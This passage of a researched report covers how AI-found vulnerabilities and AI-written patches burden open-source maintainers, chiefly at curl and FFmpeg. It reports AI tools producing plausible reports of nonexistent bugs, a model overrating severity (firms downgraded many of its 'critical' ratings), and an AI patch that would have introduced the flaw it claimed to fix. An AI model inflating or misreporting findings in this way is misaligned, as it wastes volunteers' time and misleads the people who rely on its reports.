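The most detailed account comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. From April 2019, curl paid bounties to people who reported real vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explained why the project stopped. He wrote that somewhat more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. The bounty program ended on 31 January 2026, after curl had paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

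In the first five and a half years of curl's bounty, about 65% of reports described no bug, but the team could dismiss most of those in a few minutes. A language model can produce a long, technical and plausible report about a bug that doesn't exist, and somebody has to check the details before rejecting it. In 2025 Stenberg estimated that three or four people each spent half an hour on a report, and sometimes as long as three hours. At that rate, if one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, the team would spend at least 28 hours on the other nineteen. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

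AI was only partly to blame for this. By July 2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's reports as AI slop, though he suspected that AI had misled the people behind many others. Curl's case was also unusual. HackerOne, which hosted its bounty, found no similar rise at Ruby, Node or Rails. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted bad reports, but those projects paid bounties too, so money can't be the whole explanation.

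Google had the same trouble with reports about its own code. In October 2026, after a surge of invalid AI submissions, its open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) names Google and HackerOne among the organisations that suspended some of their reporting channels. According to the security news site The Hacker News, Google had already overhauled a bounty programme to cope with AI reports by the time one Chrome release included a record 429 security fixes. Volunteers can hardly be expected to read every report if a company with a large paid security staff turns reports away.

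### Accurate reports

In March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne, which it had left when it ended the bounty. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem after the return, even though almost every report used AI to some degree. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 16% by April. Ending the bounty may have deterred careless reporters, but the AI models were also improving, and curl's figures can't separate the two effects.

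The workload still grew. By late May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, described. For each real vulnerability, the team has to:

- confirm the fault and judge how serious it is
- write a fix
- work out which versions contain the fault
- write a public advisory and correspond with the finder

Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for curl's next release, a record for the project. All the vulnerabilities found in curl in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity. Stenberg, who works on curl full time, was spending almost all day on the reports, and his wife worried about his hours for the first time. He acknowledged that the team could ignore the reports, but said its members felt responsible for software installed on so many devices.

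Curl then stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The maintainers went on holiday, reviewed neglected contributions and enjoyed programming again. Stenberg knew of no harm to users, though he admitted that it was too early to be sure. In the autumn, somebody reported the first high-severity vulnerability in curl since 2023, and the project brought forward a release to fix it. If that report had arrived in July, the team might not have read it until August.

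Accurate bug reports can overburden a volunteer even when they don't come from AI. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library for reading XML files that many large companies use. In June 2025 he wrote that he was spending several hours a week on security reports and that an unpaid volunteer couldn't keep this up. He was complaining about security reports in general and about companies that relied on his unpaid work, not specifically about AI. He stepped down later that year.

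### Are other projects like curl?

Liu and colleagues studied a much larger group of 101 open-source projects in November 2026, collecting 120,918 bug reports submitted between January 2024 and September 2026. They picked 100 projects at random from popular ones on the code-hosting site GitHub and added Linux. A language model classified each report by whether the reporter had used AI and whether the maintainers had confirmed the bug. A second model repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements. This method would miss cases where both models made the same mistake.

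The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but the total number of reports stayed fairly steady, so the average project didn't see a surge like curl's. Among the reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as the rest.

Maintainers seem to have ignored many of the bugs that AI found. When AI had found the bug itself, rather than helping a person describe one, fewer than one report in five got a reply within 30 days, and 62% never got a clear verdict. A project can often ignore an ordinary bug, but this is harder with a security bug that has a publication date and will soon appear in companies' vulnerability scanners. The study mostly leaves out reports like Big Sleep's, because it used public bug trackers and people usually send security bugs privately.

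The study also looked at reproducers, which are files or code that trigger a bug so that a maintainer can see it happen. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 AI-written reproducers (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but because the sample is small, the true rejection rate for AI-written reproducers could be much higher or lower.

AI can still be useful for reproducing bugs. Reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped reproduce the bug than similar reports without that help, but using AI to write the text made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 bugs that AI had discovered. They reran each test on the latest version of the software, had a second person check for mistakes, and stayed available for questions. When the study came out, maintainers had confirmed 37 of the bugs and rejected two. Big Sleep's reports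 also came with working tests and a human check, so they avoided the main faults that the study found, but they left the repairs to FFmpeg.

### What happened to FFmpeg in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic sent FFmpeg the patches the project had been asking for. Anthropic had used its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to look for bugs in open-source software. FFmpeg wrote on X that "there are real patches they sent" (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

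One of the patches fixed a 16-year-old bug in the decoder for H.264, which is among the most common video formats, so the bug affected more than fans of old games. The decoder used a certain number as a marker in a table, and a malicious file could make ordinary data match it. According to a technical write-up by tosanjay, the mistake dated back to 2003, and a 2010 change made it exploitable. Anthropic says automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem.

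Anthropic also hired outside security firms to check many of its findings and send them to maintainers. The firms sometimes disagreed with the model about severity. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026), the model rated a bug in FFmpeg's subtitle code "critical", although it only read one byte just before the start of a buffer. The firm Ada Logics lowered the rating to "medium". A bug in the decoder for the Dirac video format was worse, because an 83-byte file could make FFmpeg write 18,432 bytes of zeros past the end of a buffer. The model also rated this bug "critical", and the firm Calif lowered it to "high", according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026).

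Some of the other bugs were in formats about as obscure as Smush. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) concerns an old audio format from the company On2, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVN0XWJM · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) concerns a video format called Amuse Graphics Movie. The model and Ada Logics each rated both bugs "high".

| Bug | Logged by Anthropic | Sent to FFmpeg | Patch released |
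|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 24 March 2026 | 10 May | 19 May |
| Dirac | 24 March 2026 | 8 May | 15 May |
| On2 audio | 26 March 2026 | 28 May | 9 June |
| Amuse Graphics Movie | 24 March 2026 | 28 May | 11 June |

The bugs were reported to FFmpeg after six to ten weeks and then took one or two weeks to fix. Anthropic's records include the text of three fixes but not the names of the people who wrote them. The records may also make FFmpeg look faster at fixing bugs than it is, because Anthropic publishes a bug's details only after its disclosure period ends, and bugs not yet fixed could be missing.

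The results across all projects are less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. That share should rise because patches take time. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but lowered the severity ratings of 132 of the 302 that the model had rated critical. A volunteer who trusted the model's ratings would often have dropped other work for bugs that were not critical.

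Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without this outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for that. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also reduced its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another. Hiring firms to triage findings therefore relieved maintainers of only some of the work.

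In June 2026 the start-up depthfirst announced 21 more bugs in FFmpeg, all previously unknown ("zero-days"). depthfirst's *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg* puts the total cost at about $1,000, a tenth of what it says Anthropic spent, and says each bug came with an input that triggers it. The bugs were in various parts of the program, including the decoder for the web video format VP9, and eight had CVE numbers when depthfirst published.

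During the 2025 dispute, one of Google's defenders valued this kind of discovery at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Depthfirst's run cost less than $50 per bug, though that presumably leaves out the cost of developing the agent. It also leaves out the time FFmpeg's developers needed to deal with 21 reports. When bugs are this cheap to find, a report on its own contributes less than it used to, because the repair now accounts for most of the expense.

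### How much work does a patch save?

Google began supplying patches with some of its own reports on 29 July 2026. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory fault in a C or C++ project, it passes the details to Google's patch-writing agent, CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a fix. Google tests the fix before attaching it to the report. Kilian and Ingram (2026) wrote in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google's engineers would review the patches during the trial phase and that projects could opt out. Google does not send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code.

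FFmpeg is written largely in C and already uses OSS-Fuzz, so it seems to qualify unless its rules or settings exclude it. The patches could help with a backlog like the 57 open OSS-Fuzz issues that Niedermayer counted in August 2025. But the scheme covers bugs found by fuzzing, and FFmpeg's public complaint was about reports from Big Sleep. Kilian and Ingram didn't mention FFmpeg or the dispute, and they didn't say how many patches maintainers had accepted.

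They did concede that many AI-written patches had cost maintainers more time than they saved. Curl's experience shows how that can happen. In November 2026 Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities, many with patches, through a scanning service that a curl maintainer had signed up for. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so most of the reports were useful. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a few patches were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. One proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

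Liu and colleagues identified 83 proposed fixes that were clearly AI-generated. Maintainers used 14 and rejected 45. They also rejected about half of the fixes from other sources, so people's suggestions were often wrong as well.

One advantage of patches over written reports is that a computer can test them. Curl runs about 200 automated checks on proposed code, and Stenberg said that nobody needs to spend time on a contribution until it passes. But a patch that passes still needs a reviewer who knows the code. FFmpeg's fix for the Dirac bug changed only two lines, one of which enlarged a buffer, and no set of tests can show that the new size is enough for every possible file. Maintainers also have to look after the code they accept, and deal with anything it breaks, for as long as they support the decoder.

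A tested patch is therefore most useful when the bug is real, the fix is small, and the sender will answer questions and make corrections. Google could reasonably have offered that for the Smush bug. It would have saved Niedermayer and Lauss some work, though probably not most of it, since Lauss didn't settle for the first proposed repair.

### Would money help?

Money can pay for the work that remains after someone sends a patch. On 17 March 2026, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million for open-source security. Alpha-Omega, a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) manage the money. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, said the money would help maintainers handle a "flood of AI-generated findings" and get fixes to users.

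That is close to what FFmpeg had asked for, and 125 times its $100,000 grant. But the announcement didn't give Google's share, name any projects that would receive money or mention the dispute. It is unclear whether any of the money reached FFmpeg.

PiunikaWeb reported that Anthropic had promised $100 million in computing credits and donations for open-source security. Credits can help projects scan or repair their code with AI, but they don't pay maintainers to review the results.

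Companies already pay for curl support contracts that let some of its developers work full time, but those developers still had more reports than they could comfortably handle in 2026. Stenberg wanted to hire more people, but thought money would come too late to help with the immediate surge. New maintainers need time to learn the code, and experienced ones have to teach them.

Companies also had little reason to start paying. During curl's month off in July, only customers with support contracts could get help with vulnerabilities. Stenberg had thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did.
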